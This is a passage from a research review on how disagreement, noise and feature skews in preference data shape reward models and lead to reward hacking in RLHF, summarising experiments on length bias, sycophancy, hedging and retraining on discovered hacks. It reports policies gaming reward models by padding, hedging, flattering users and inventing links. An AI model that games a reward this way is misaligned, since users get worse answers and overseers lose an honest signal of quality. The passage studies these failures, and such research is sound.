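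One of these models predicted HelpSteer2 ratings directly. The average difference between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. Divisive pairs fell in between, at 1.22 overall and 1.34 for those with significant preferences in both directions.

Training on every vote separately preserves the split that a majority label hides, but it made the Bradley-Terry models less decisive everywhere. On MultiPref, the average probability they gave to the higher-scored answer fell from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs and from 66% to 58% on agreed ties. In both cases, the score gap roughly halved. A reward model's only input is the text, so unless the text reveals which pairs will divide people, the model can fit the extra dissent only by lowering its confidence in general.

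The researchers tested whether a small score gap identifies divisive pairs by computing the probability that a significantly divisive pair has a smaller gap than another pair, which would be 0.5 under random guessing.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
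| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, older training method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new training method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probabilities of ratings 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

All the models that predict a single score did slightly worse than guessing, and so did two public reward models with 27 and 70 billion parameters. Models that predict a distribution of scores did better, but 0.615 is still weak. If the detection scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, a cut-off that caught only 19% of the divisive pairs would wrongly flag 10% of the others.

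Annotators' labels for a pair can vary widely without the reward model's output reflecting the disagreement. Replacing human annotators with language models may also remove evidence of that disagreement from the data. In one test on MultiPref, a language model judge named a winner on 73.8% of the pairs that divided human annotators and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on.

### Separating a mean from a variance

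A reward model that predicts a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer treats an annotator's opinion of the answer as a draw from a normal distribution. The probability of choosing A over B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that preferences alone can never settle the scale of $r$ and $s$. As with noise and quality spread, multiplying them all by the same number leaves every probability unchanged.

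Their remedy is to judge answers singly against two fixed standards, called anchors, such as "acceptable" and "good". Let $\tau_1 < \tau_2$ be the scores that correspond to the standards, let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that an answer meets them, and let $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. Then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

If the standard for "acceptable" is 0 and the standard for "good" is 1, an answer that 84% of annotators find acceptable and 50% find good has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If only 69% find it acceptable and 50% find it good, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. One standard would not be enough to determine both values, because an answer that 84% find acceptable could also have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.

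The graded votes in *Diverging Preferences* can set the scale of the reward scores in a similar way. Its new training method defines a tie as a score difference below 0.5 and a significant preference as one of at least 1.5. The older method ignores ties and preference strength, so it doesn't set the scale, which may partly explain why it did worse.

Fang and colleagues derived their anchor labels from model scores instead of collecting them from people. They scored each answer with an existing reward model, Skywork, or with one of two DeepSeek language models, and placed the standards at a low and a high quantile of those scores. In the argument above, $q_1$ and $q_2$ describe how opinions of one answer vary, but an external score assigns it only one value. The learned variance may therefore reflect how hard that score is to predict as well as how much people disagree.

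### Anchors and reward hacking

Fang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with several votes per pair, MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, which had about 8,000 to 40,000 pairs each after preprocessing. The baselines were a Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares, another trained on majority labels, and a mean-and-variance model without anchors. For reward models with 3 billion parameters trained on MultiPref, the baselines reached 71.7%, 75.9% and 73.2% accuracy, respectively, on RewardBench, a public test set. The three anchored versions reached 78.4% to 82.1%. On another benchmark, PPE-P, the anchored version with labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% of the Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares.

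Fang and colleagues then used the MultiPref models to train a 1-billion-parameter policy with PPO on 20,000 prompts. UltraRM, a public 13-billion-parameter reward model, supplied the gold reward on 500 held-out prompts. The gold reward soon fell for the policies trained against the majority-label model and the mean-and-variance model without anchors, which they attribute to reward hacking. It stayed high throughout for the policy trained against the model with anchors. All three baselines had done about equally well under best-of-n, a weaker form of optimisation that had not exposed the difference.

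These results don't show that label variance predicts reward hacking. The baselines didn't have the anchor labels, which carry information from a strong external model about the quality of individual answers. A Bradley-Terry model given the same labels might have resisted hacking too.

Comparing the two Bradley-Terry baselines comes closer to isolating the effect of the votes, because both were trained on the same pairs. Fang and colleagues report a rapid decline only for the majority-label version. But that version had larger score gaps, and doubling every score has the same effect on training as halving the KL penalty. Unless the scores were first put on a common scale, the majority-label policy was trained with a weaker KL penalty relative to its scores, which could cause the faster decline even if both reward models err in the same places.

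A further best-of-n experiment avoids both problems. The researchers ranked answers by a quantile of the predicted distribution instead of its mean, such as the 10% quantile, which is the mean minus 1.28 standard deviations. Lower quantiles gave higher gold rewards with the same anchored model, so its predicted variance seems to identify answers whose mean score is too high. However, this variance comes from a trained model, and developers could not have calculated it directly from the votes.

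### Equally good answers with different scores

Near-equal quality causes problems even when annotators never disagree. The most direct evidence comes from *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which calls a reward model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good answers. For example, a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon 2019 has at least two correct answers: Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Skywork's first reward model scored Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3, which is lower than the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, a wrong answer.

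The paper replaces pairwise accuracy with two measures. Discriminative ability is the probability that a better answer outscores a worse one by more than a set tolerance, and specificity is the probability that two equally good answers score within that tolerance of each other. A reward model whose errors are smaller than half the gap between quality levels, but never exactly equal, orders every unequal pair correctly and still has zero specificity at zero tolerance. Common benchmarks do not detect this failure because they mostly contain pairs with a clear winner.

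The size of the errors may matter less than expected. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average score and usually divides by their standard deviation. If all the answers are equally good, the differences between their scores are errors, and the division enlarges small ones. Eight equally good answers whose scores differ by hundredths of a point then affect the policy as much as eight whose scores differ by tens of points.

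To connect oversensitivity with reward hacking, Viswanathan and colleagues built preference data in which they knew the reason for every label. In 80% or 90% of pairs, the two answers had the same tone but only one followed precise instructions. In the remaining pairs, the answers were equally correct, but the label always favoured the one with hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They trained reward models on these mixtures, then trained policies against the reward models.

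With 20% hedging pairs, the policy first got better at following instructions, then got worse as hedging words became more common. By the end, it inserted "possibly" into answers to a riddle where the word made no sense. With 10%, performance also declined, though without such blatant hedging.

The answers in each hedging pair are equally good, but the labels have zero variance, so filtering out split votes would remove none of the pairs. If annotators had been evenly divided about hedging, the same pairs would not have consistently trained the reward model to favour it. Disagreement about equally good answers can therefore be a good sign, because unanimity means that something other than quality decided the vote.

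### What binning the scores changed

The fix in *Discretizing Reward Models* is to group similar scores into bins. The reward model scores each answer four times, each time with a random 2% of its internal units switched off, which gives a rough estimate of the score's uncertainty. Answers whose scores are likely to be close go into the same bin and receive the same whole-number reward. If every answer to a prompt lands in one bin, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

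In the hedging experiment, binning reduced the hedging and preserved performance on the instructions. Clipping extreme scores, a simpler fix, worked when 10% of the pairs were hedging pairs but failed badly at 20%.

Viswanathan and colleagues also tried binning on four public reward models. They measured discriminative ability and specificity on benchmark questions with several correct answers, then trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on a mixture of prompts. The last two columns give its scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, after training with a weak KL penalty. Llama scored 47.2 before training.

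| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw → binned | Specificity, raw → binned | MATH, raw | MATH, binned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 50.1 | 47.8 |
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 48.0 | 49.6 |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 39.5 | 45.9 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 19.1 | 38.0 |

The specificity figures assume that all wrong answers to a question are equally bad, which is doubtful. Across three test sets and two penalty strengths, binning gave a clearly better policy in 10 of 24 comparisons and made no clear difference in the other 14. For GRM and ArmoRM, binning reduced the policy's decline on MATH but still left it below its starting level.

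Coarser scores also contain less information, so a policy may hack less simply because it learns more slowly. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that binning could lower a model's peak ability in this way.

In a small check of whether specificity predicts damage, the four reward models ranked in the same order by specificity as by raw MATH results. With a stronger KL penalty, though, Skywork V1 scored slightly higher than V2, which matches their order by discriminative ability instead. Four reward models are too few to show which measure is the better predictor. Both measures also describe a finished reward model, and estimating them from preference data would require pairs known to be equally good.

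### Sorting pairs by training loss

Most public datasets have only one label per pair, so their label variance is unknown. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) lists estimated noise rates for five public datasets, taken from a 2024 paper by Yang Gao, Dana Alon and Donald Metzler: 15–37% for MT-Bench, 21–27% for the TL;DR summaries, 22–36% for Chatbot Arena, 36–42% for SHP and 35% for WebGPT. The upper figure for TL;DR equals the 27% of comparisons on which the researchers behind *Learning to summarize from human feedback* disagreed with one another. This suggests that the estimates count disagreement as noise whatever its cause.

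Zhang, Jing and colleagues used the training loss instead of votes. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF dialogues for several passes and recorded the loss on each pair after each pass. They called the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss robust, the half with the highest average loss non-robust, and the half whose loss varied most between passes ambiguous. The ambiguous half overlaps with the other two. They then trained a reward model on each half and a policy against each reward model, and used GPT-4 to compare the policies' answers with reference answers.

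| Pairs used | Helpfulness: wins | Helpfulness: losses | Harmlessness: wins | Harmlessness: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust half | 40.7% | 21.6% | 64.3% | 17.7% |
| All pairs | 32.0% | 25.0% | 40.3% | 20.7% |
| Non-robust half | 20.3% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 20.0% |
| Ambiguous half | 25.3% | 47.4% | 23.3% | 18.0% |

Training on the low-loss half of the data gave a better policy than training on all of it, but the other, non-robust half was not necessarily mislabelled. The paper puts the noise in HH-RLHF at 20–30%, so even if every wrong label fell in the non-robust half, only 40–60% of that half would be wrong. The policy trained on the non-robust half still won more often than it lost on harmlessness.

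The published examples also suggest a mix of causes. In one non-robust pair, the chosen answer explains how to hide evidence and the rejected one declines to help. The label may be a mistake, or the annotator may have put helpfulness above caution. The ambiguous examples include two recipes for homemade pizza, which look more like near-equal answers.

High loss identifies wrong labels when nothing else makes pairs hard to fit. When researchers flipped 40% of labels at random, 78% of the pairs in the highest-loss 40% had flipped labels. But a consistent minority taste also produces high loss, because the reward model learns the majority's taste, which conflicts with the minority's labels. Filtering out high-loss pairs would therefore remove minority preferences along with wrong labels.

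In Collaborative Reward Modeling, the main method of *Two Minds Better Than One*, two reward models choose low-loss pairs for each other so that neither reinforces its own mistakes. Without added noise, this raised accuracy on RewardBench from 66.5% to 77.6%, compared with 71.2% when a single model filtered its own data. These gains are in accuracy, and the paper's evidence linking noise to reward hacking comes only from experiments with injected noise. With 30% of labels flipped, the gold reward declined late in PPO training and the policy moved further from its starting point than one trained on clean labels.

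### Telling the causes apart

Counting votes cannot distinguish disagreement caused by near-equal quality from disagreement caused by differing values, however many people vote. If everyone is indifferent between answers A and B and picks at random, a randomly chosen annotator votes for A half the time. The same is true if half the population firmly prefers A and the other half firmly prefers B. In both cases, four annotators split 2–2 on 37.5% of such pairs and 3–1 on 50%.

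Occasional mistakes are easier to distinguish because they rarely split the vote evenly. If four annotators each have a 10% chance of choosing the wrong answer on a pair with an obvious winner, they split 2–2 only 5% of the time. A 3–1 vote is still hard to interpret because these mistakes produce one 29% of the time.

Other measurements should differ between the causes. The table shows what to expect when only one cause is present. These predictions come from the definitions, not from experiments.

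| Measurement | Mistake | Near-equal quality | Differing values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person labels the pair again | Usually corrects the label | Often switches | Repeats the choice |
| Strength of opposing votes | Can be strong | Slight, or a tie | Often strong on both sides |
| Several people rate each answer | One rating stands apart | Both answers get similar ratings | At least one answer gets both high and low ratings |
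| Same person labels similar pairs | No pattern | No pattern | Dissents in the same direction |

Repeat labelling is the most informative of these. Annotators who are indifferent between two answers agree with their own earlier choices no more often than with other people's, whereas annotators who disagree because their values differ agree with themselves far more often. A developer could have annotators relabel a sample of pairs some weeks later, then compare how often they agree with themselves and with each other. If the two rates are equal, a more careful check of the same pairs can show whether the disagreement comes from mistakes or from near-equal answers.

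Ratings of single answers, where they already exist, as in HelpSteer2, can help distinguish near-equal answers from divisive ones without new annotation. If everyone gives both answers a 3, the answers are probably close in quality. If some people give an answer 1 and others give it 5, they may want different things, though a serious error that some of them missed would look the same. The best detector of divisive pairs in *Diverging Preferences* used this signal by multiplying the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5, and reached 0.648.

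## Features that chosen answers share

Votes record how strongly annotators preferred an answer, but not what they liked about it. In Viswanathan and colleagues' hedging experiment, the labels always favoured the answer with hedging words, and the policy learned to hedge. To find such a pattern, an auditor must measure features of the answers and check how well each one predicts the label.

### Counting the pairs that differ

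When an answer either has a feature or lacks it, only pairs in which exactly one answer has the feature are informative. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, counted such pairs in a sample of 2,500 from the Skywork preference collection, which developers have used to train many of the best open reward models. An answer won 65.5% of the time when it alone was formatted as a list, and 54.4% of the time when it alone contained jargon. It takes about 40 such pairs to distinguish a 65.5% win rate from chance, but about 500, or a fifth of the sample, to distinguish a 54.4% win rate.

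Auditors also report the correlation between the label and the difference in the feature. If the answers differ in a share $d$ of pairs, the answer with the feature wins a share $w$ of those, and the order of the two answers is random, the correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{d}\,(2w-1).$$

A feature with a win rate of 65.5% has a correlation of 0.31 with the label if all pairs differ in the feature, but only 0.10 if a tenth of them do. A rare feature can therefore be in the chosen answer every time the two answers differ in it and still barely correlate with the label, much like the planted final digit in the Sudoku grids of Pang and colleagues.

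Neither statistic shows that annotators want the feature. Answers with lists may be chosen more often because more careful answers tend to contain lists. One remedy is to measure many features at once and estimate how much each changes an answer's chance of being chosen when the others are equal. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A logistic regression on these comparisons correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

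No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features, and truthfulness also helped. These estimates control only for the 23 features in the regression, as judged by GPT-4.

A regression of this kind also averages over contexts. A numbered list suits a recipe but is out of place in a letter of condolence, so its average effect could be close to zero. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, also studied HH-RLHF and found that individual features had weak effects, while interactions between them influenced what reward models learned.

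### Testing the reward model on rewritten answers

The second half of an audit tests whether the reward model has learned the feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each one, GPT-4o answered a query, rewrote its answer to add more of the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The test pair consisted of the two rewrites and left out the original answer, because rewriting tends to change other things too.

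Each feature had 100 pairs, and three people judged each pair. Crowd workers judged the pairs for every feature except vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because the questions required expertise. The published prompt for removing structure is the same as the one for removing flattery. This is presumably a copying mistake, since using that prompt would have left the lists in place.

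Four reward models trained on the Skywork data disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, a disagreement the paper calls miscalibration. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but about 13% to 15% for structure. Only two features have reported win rates in the training data, and the one with the larger skew was far less miscalibrated. An auditor who used skew to decide which of the two to fix first would have chosen the wrong one, though two features are too few to establish a general rule.

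Miscalibration is probably low because people like lists. The reward models scored the list version higher on 89.5% of the rewritten pairs, and people chose it about equally often. Two judges who independently picked the list version at that rate would disagree on only 19% of pairs, so the low miscalibration is partly a result of both rates being high.

Answers with more jargon won slightly more than half the time in the training data, but when people compared two versions of the same answer, they chose the one with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. In ordinary data, jargon may come with expertise, which annotators may reward. The reward models favoured the jargon version on 47.5% of pairs. Independent choices at these two rates would differ on 49% of pairs, so the reward models' scores contained essentially no information about which version people preferred.

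The paper's summary figures are harder to interpret. The correlation between feature and preference, averaged over the five features, was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The human average combines a liking for lists with a dislike of jargon and padding. Noise in human votes also pulls their correlations towards zero, whereas a reward model always ranks a given pair the same way.

The human judges agreed least about length and sycophancy. The reported agreement rates imply that all three judges were unanimous on only about 16% of length pairs and 22% of sycophancy pairs, after excluding ties and three-way splits. Three judges choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous 25% of the time, although the option to vote for a tie makes unanimity less likely. Some of the miscalibration on these two features may therefore come from the human judgments rather than the reward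 models.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three language models as judges. The models chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Developers who replace human annotators with such judges may therefore introduce a skew toward sycophancy.

### How a small skew becomes a habit

Even a slight skew might matter to a policy, though Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train one. By a rough calculation under the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate of 54.4% corresponds to a bonus of 0.18 points for jargon, and 65.5% corresponds to 0.64 points for lists. A reward model that learned exactly these bonuses would always score an answer with jargon or lists above an otherwise identical answer without them.

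Optimisation has a similar effect. If a feature earns a bonus of $b$ and the rest of the score is unrelated to it, the bonus multiplies the odds that the optimal policy uses the feature by $\exp(b/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. At $\beta = 0.04$, the jargon bonus multiplies the odds by 82, which would take jargon from 10% of answers to 90%. The larger bonus for lists would put them in practically every answer. Real training usually stops well short of the optimum, but the calculation suggests that the size of a skew may be a poor guide to how common the feature eventually becomes.

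Length is the best-documented of these features. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and then policies, all based on Llama 7B, on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers, Stack uses upvotes on technical questions, and RLCD contains dialogues with two replies from a language model, one generated to be better and the other to be worse. Always picking the longer answer matched the labels only slightly more often than chance in each dataset, but the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

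PPO then made the answers longer. To see how much of the gain in proxy reward came from length, the researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared scores before and after training within each range.

| Dataset | Average tokens before PPO | Average tokens after PPO | Share of reward gain at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% |
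| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is unreliable because the new answers were so much longer that few shared a group with old ones. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the answers grew less, and the share was still only 15%. The figure for Stack may be higher because its answers were close to the length limit from the start.

The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. On the three datasets, simulated annotators preferred the resulting answers over those from the starting policy 56%, 59% and 64% of the time, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for the real reward models. Simulated annotators may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain these results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy on WebGPT and RLCD produced longer text than the formula did, yet won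 only 48% and 52% of comparisons.

The experiment shows that a slight imbalance in the labels preceded a strong preference in the reward model, and that most of the policy's reward gain on two datasets came from that preference. This is weaker than reward hacking in the strict sense, because measured quality rose along with the proxy.

The evidence on sycophancy is more mixed. Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. With more optimisation, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, possibly because the preference model also rewarded several other features. Best-of-n also gave less truthful answers with this preference model than with a version prompted to prefer truthful answers. Their audit covered HH-RLHF, while Claude 2's preference model was trained on a different mixture of data, so the optimisation results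 do not directly test whether such an audit can predict the effects of optimisation.

Sycophancy may also come from sources other than preference labels. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 open models from five families at the available stages between pretraining and release. The habit of dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the pretrained models, but every model showed it after further training, which includes fine-tuning on example answers as well as on preferences. An audit of preference pairs would not find a habit that comes from the example answers.

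### Inspecting concepts before optimisation

All these audits begin with a list of features that someone already suspects. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead generated the list with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, each active on only a few texts. Some features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as refusing a request or discussing scripture. They applied the autoencoder to both answers of each pair in Dolci, a public preference dataset, and grouped features that tend to be active together.

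Their first method asks on which topics the labels favour or oppose a concept. It has four steps:

1. Group the pairs by the concepts that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer the annotator chose.
2. For each pair, score a feature +1 if it is active only in the chosen answer, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise.
3. Average the scores over the features that make up the concept and over the pairs on one topic, then subtract the average over all other pairs.
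4. Repeat the calculation on two halves of the data and keep only results with the same sign in both.

Suppose refusals appear in 10% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected ones on some topic, an average difference of −0.20. If the average difference elsewhere is +0.05, subtracting it gives −0.25, and training on this topic's labels makes the policy refuse less. The subtraction removes differences that exist throughout the dataset only because chosen answers are longer and activate more features. It would also remove a real bias that was equally strong on every topic.

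A second method starts from groups of similar prompts and looks for concepts that distinguish chosen from rejected answers within each group. A group may contain only about 0.1% of the data, so this can reveal patterns that hold only for a narrow set of prompts.

To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci with DPO and compared its answers before and after training. The predicted change in each concept explained 90% of the variation in the observed change for the first method and 58% for the second. The prompts came from Dolci, so these results don't show that the predictions hold on other prompts. DPO also trains on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model, so the experiment didn't test whether the methods can predict a reward model's errors.

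The methods also led to specific hypotheses. GPT-5-mini described the groups of features, and the researchers read examples. The first method suggested that the labels rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained policy did refuse fewer harmful requests on standard safety tests. It also refused fewer harmless ones, so the policy had become more compliant in general. The second method pointed to four narrower habits:

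- flattering users who asked about speculative physics;
- writing fan fiction with questionable content;
- recognising which benchmark a question came from;
- adding links to answers on sensitive topics, nearly all of them invented.

All four increased after DPO. Bhalla and colleagues present these as some of the most striking cases, so the four successes don't indicate how often such hypotheses are right. The method also gives little information about habits the model already has. On general tests of sycophancy, the policy scored high before DPO and changed only slightly, possibly because other training data had already taught it to agree.

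### Changing the data to remove a skew

If a reward model learns from labels to favour a feature, training it on pairs where the rejected answer has that feature should weaken the preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this by taking pairs in which neither answer had the feature, using GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and keeping the label. They then fine-tuned the four reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these counterfactual pairs for each feature. For the structure and jargon features, they also included some ordinary pairs. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but it did not fall for every feature.

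| Feature | Change in how often the reward model favours it (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The preference for the feature fell in all five cases, but miscalibration clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. It rose for structure and sycophancy, by amounts small enough to be due to chance. Another plausible explanation is that the answer with the feature loses in every added pair, which teaches the reward model to penalise the feature. Before the change, the reward models favoured lists about as often as people did and sycophancy less often than people did, so a penalty would move them away from human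 judgement.

The experiment shows that preference data can shift a reward model's biases, but not that the original skew caused them, because the added pairs would also counteract a bias left over from pretraining. RewardBench scores hardly changed even though the preference for jargon fell by 26 points, so that benchmark would not have revealed the bias or its reduction.

Singhal and colleagues removed the length skew by balancing each dataset so that, for any given difference in length, the longer answer was chosen as often as the shorter one.

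| Dataset | Correlation of score with length, before → after | Pairwise accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 → −0.13 | 61.5% → 52.6% |
| Stack | 0.55 → −0.09 | 70% → 61.9% |
| RLCD | 0.67 → 0.62 | 80% → 73.1% |

Balancing the WebGPT data by length eliminated the reward model's preference for longer answers, but also nearly all of its accuracy. On RLCD, the reward model still preferred longer answers almost as strongly after balancing, even though length no longer predicted the label, possibly because length still predicted it in combination with other features. An auditor who found no length skew in the balanced RLCD data would have wrongly concluded that the reward model was free of length bias.

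Bhalla and colleagues had similar trouble with their four narrow habits. Their best interventions reduced each habit on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links. For fan fiction, they filtered out the preference pairs that matched telltale patterns, but DPO still strengthened the habit somewhat. They found many more such texts in the data for the earlier fine-tuning stage, and they suspect that the remaining preference pairs amplified the habit through related behaviour.

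### Pressure on correlated features

A successful correction can also make something else worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that removing the reward for one feature often redirects optimisation to others that correlate with it. A simple case shows how this works. Suppose that the features of the starting policy's answers are normally distributed and that the proxy reward is a weighted sum of them. The optimal policy then shifts the average of feature $j$ by

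$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k c_{jk}\,g_k,$$

where $g_k$ is the weight of feature $k$ in the reward and $c_{jk}$ is the covariance of features $j$ and $k$ among the starting policy's answers. Let the features be length and expressed confidence, each with a standard deviation of 1. The reward gives length a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.5, and $\beta$ is 1. A developer then removes the reward for length.

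| Correlation of length and confidence | Shift in length, before → after the fix | Shift in confidence, before → after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.8 → −0.2 | 0.1 → 0.5 |
| 0 | 1.0 → 0 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| +0.4 | 1.2 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 0.5 |

Removing the reward for length makes the policy more confident if long answers tend to hedge, because the reward had been holding confidence down. It makes the policy less confident if long answers tend to be more confident. The rows differ only in the starting policy, so a developer could not distinguish the three cases by calculating anything from the preference pairs or the reward model's scores on them.

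Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They construct four starting policies for which every score on the audited answers is identical, even if the auditor knows the true reward of those answers. The same correction works without side effects on the first policy, works but shifts another unwanted feature on the second, does harm through such a shift on the third, and overcorrects on the fourth. A developer therefore cannot certify a fix from audit data alone, but can sample answers from the starting policy and measure the correlations there, although these may change during training. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model with best-of-n or a short training run on at least two starting policies, while tracking length, confidence and sycophancy.

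In their own experiment, they trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Confidence and accuracy stayed the same in training without the penalty, so the penalty caused these changes.

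It is less certain how the penalty led to the errors. Lamparth and colleagues point out that shortening an answer discourages hedging, which reward models tend to treat as a lack of confidence. But the policy may also have answered worse because it had less room to work out an answer, and the 0.04 rise in confidence is small compared with the 15-point loss in accuracy.

Another correlation they measured did not lead to a visible shift. Among 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, replies that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. This suggests that a length penalty might increase sycophancy, but in the GRPO runs the policy did not give in to users significantly more often. This is a loose test, because siding with someone in a quarrel differs from giving up a correct answer.

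Suppressing one feature can also reduce others correlated with it, as in the last row of the table. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress one of five formatting habits (bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes), the others usually declined too. They attribute some of this to detectors that responded to decorative style in general. Methods based on single autoencoder features affected the other habits less, but also reduced the targeted one less.

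Pooling answers across prompts can also hide a length bias. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction that removes the relationship between score and length. Across five reward models, it cut the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled answers to all prompts. But best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts, four of the five corrected models scored shorter answers higher. For three of those four, this bias was stronger than their length bias before the correction. On a set of school mathematics problems, all five scored longer answers higher after the correction.

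Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases. Twelve reported an improvement in the trained policy but did not track other unwanted features, and none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

### Retraining on discovered hacks

Developers could instead let a policy find the reward model's weaknesses and then add those to the preference data. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, as part of their work on Dynalize, a method that looks for hacks during training and penalises them. In their main task, counselling, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen policy wrote the counsellor's next reply, and the reward model was trained on about 30,000 pairs based on psychologists' annotations.

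Training against the reward model alone raised the proxy reward throughout. Over the same training, the score on MindEval, a separate test of counselling quality, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel experiment on creative writing, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

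With Dynalize, a second language model read samples of the policy's answers every five steps and described suspicious patterns in the ones the reward model favoured. A judge then subtracted half a point for each of these patterns that an answer contained. In the counselling task, this process produced 20 penalties and kept the final MindEval score at 3.80.

The researchers then used the patterns to build about 15,000 new preference pairs, half as many again as the original set. In each pair, the preferred reply contained none of the listed patterns, and the rejected reply to the same prompt contained at least one. They retrained the reward model on both the old and new pairs. Its accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a new policy against it, MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. Most of the patterns Dynalize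 found this time differed from the earlier ones.

Some of that difference may come from the language model that writes the descriptions, which might list different patterns even if the policy behaved the same way. Baldo and colleagues also ran Dynalize on longer conversations with the original reward model, which gives a rough comparison. Some of the same patterns reappeared, including several questions stacked into one. This makes it more likely that the retrained reward model had acquired different weaknesses, or exposed ones that the policy had not needed to exploit before.

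The way they chose the new pairs may have contributed to the result. A preferred reply had to avoid the known hacks and score in the top quarter under the old reward model. If the old model also overrated some feature nobody had noticed, high-scoring replies would tend to have more of it, and training on the new pairs would lead the retrained model to reward it again. Having psychologists choose between the replies would have avoided this, but it would have required 15,000 more expert judgements.

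## How far the relations carry across tasks, datasets and models

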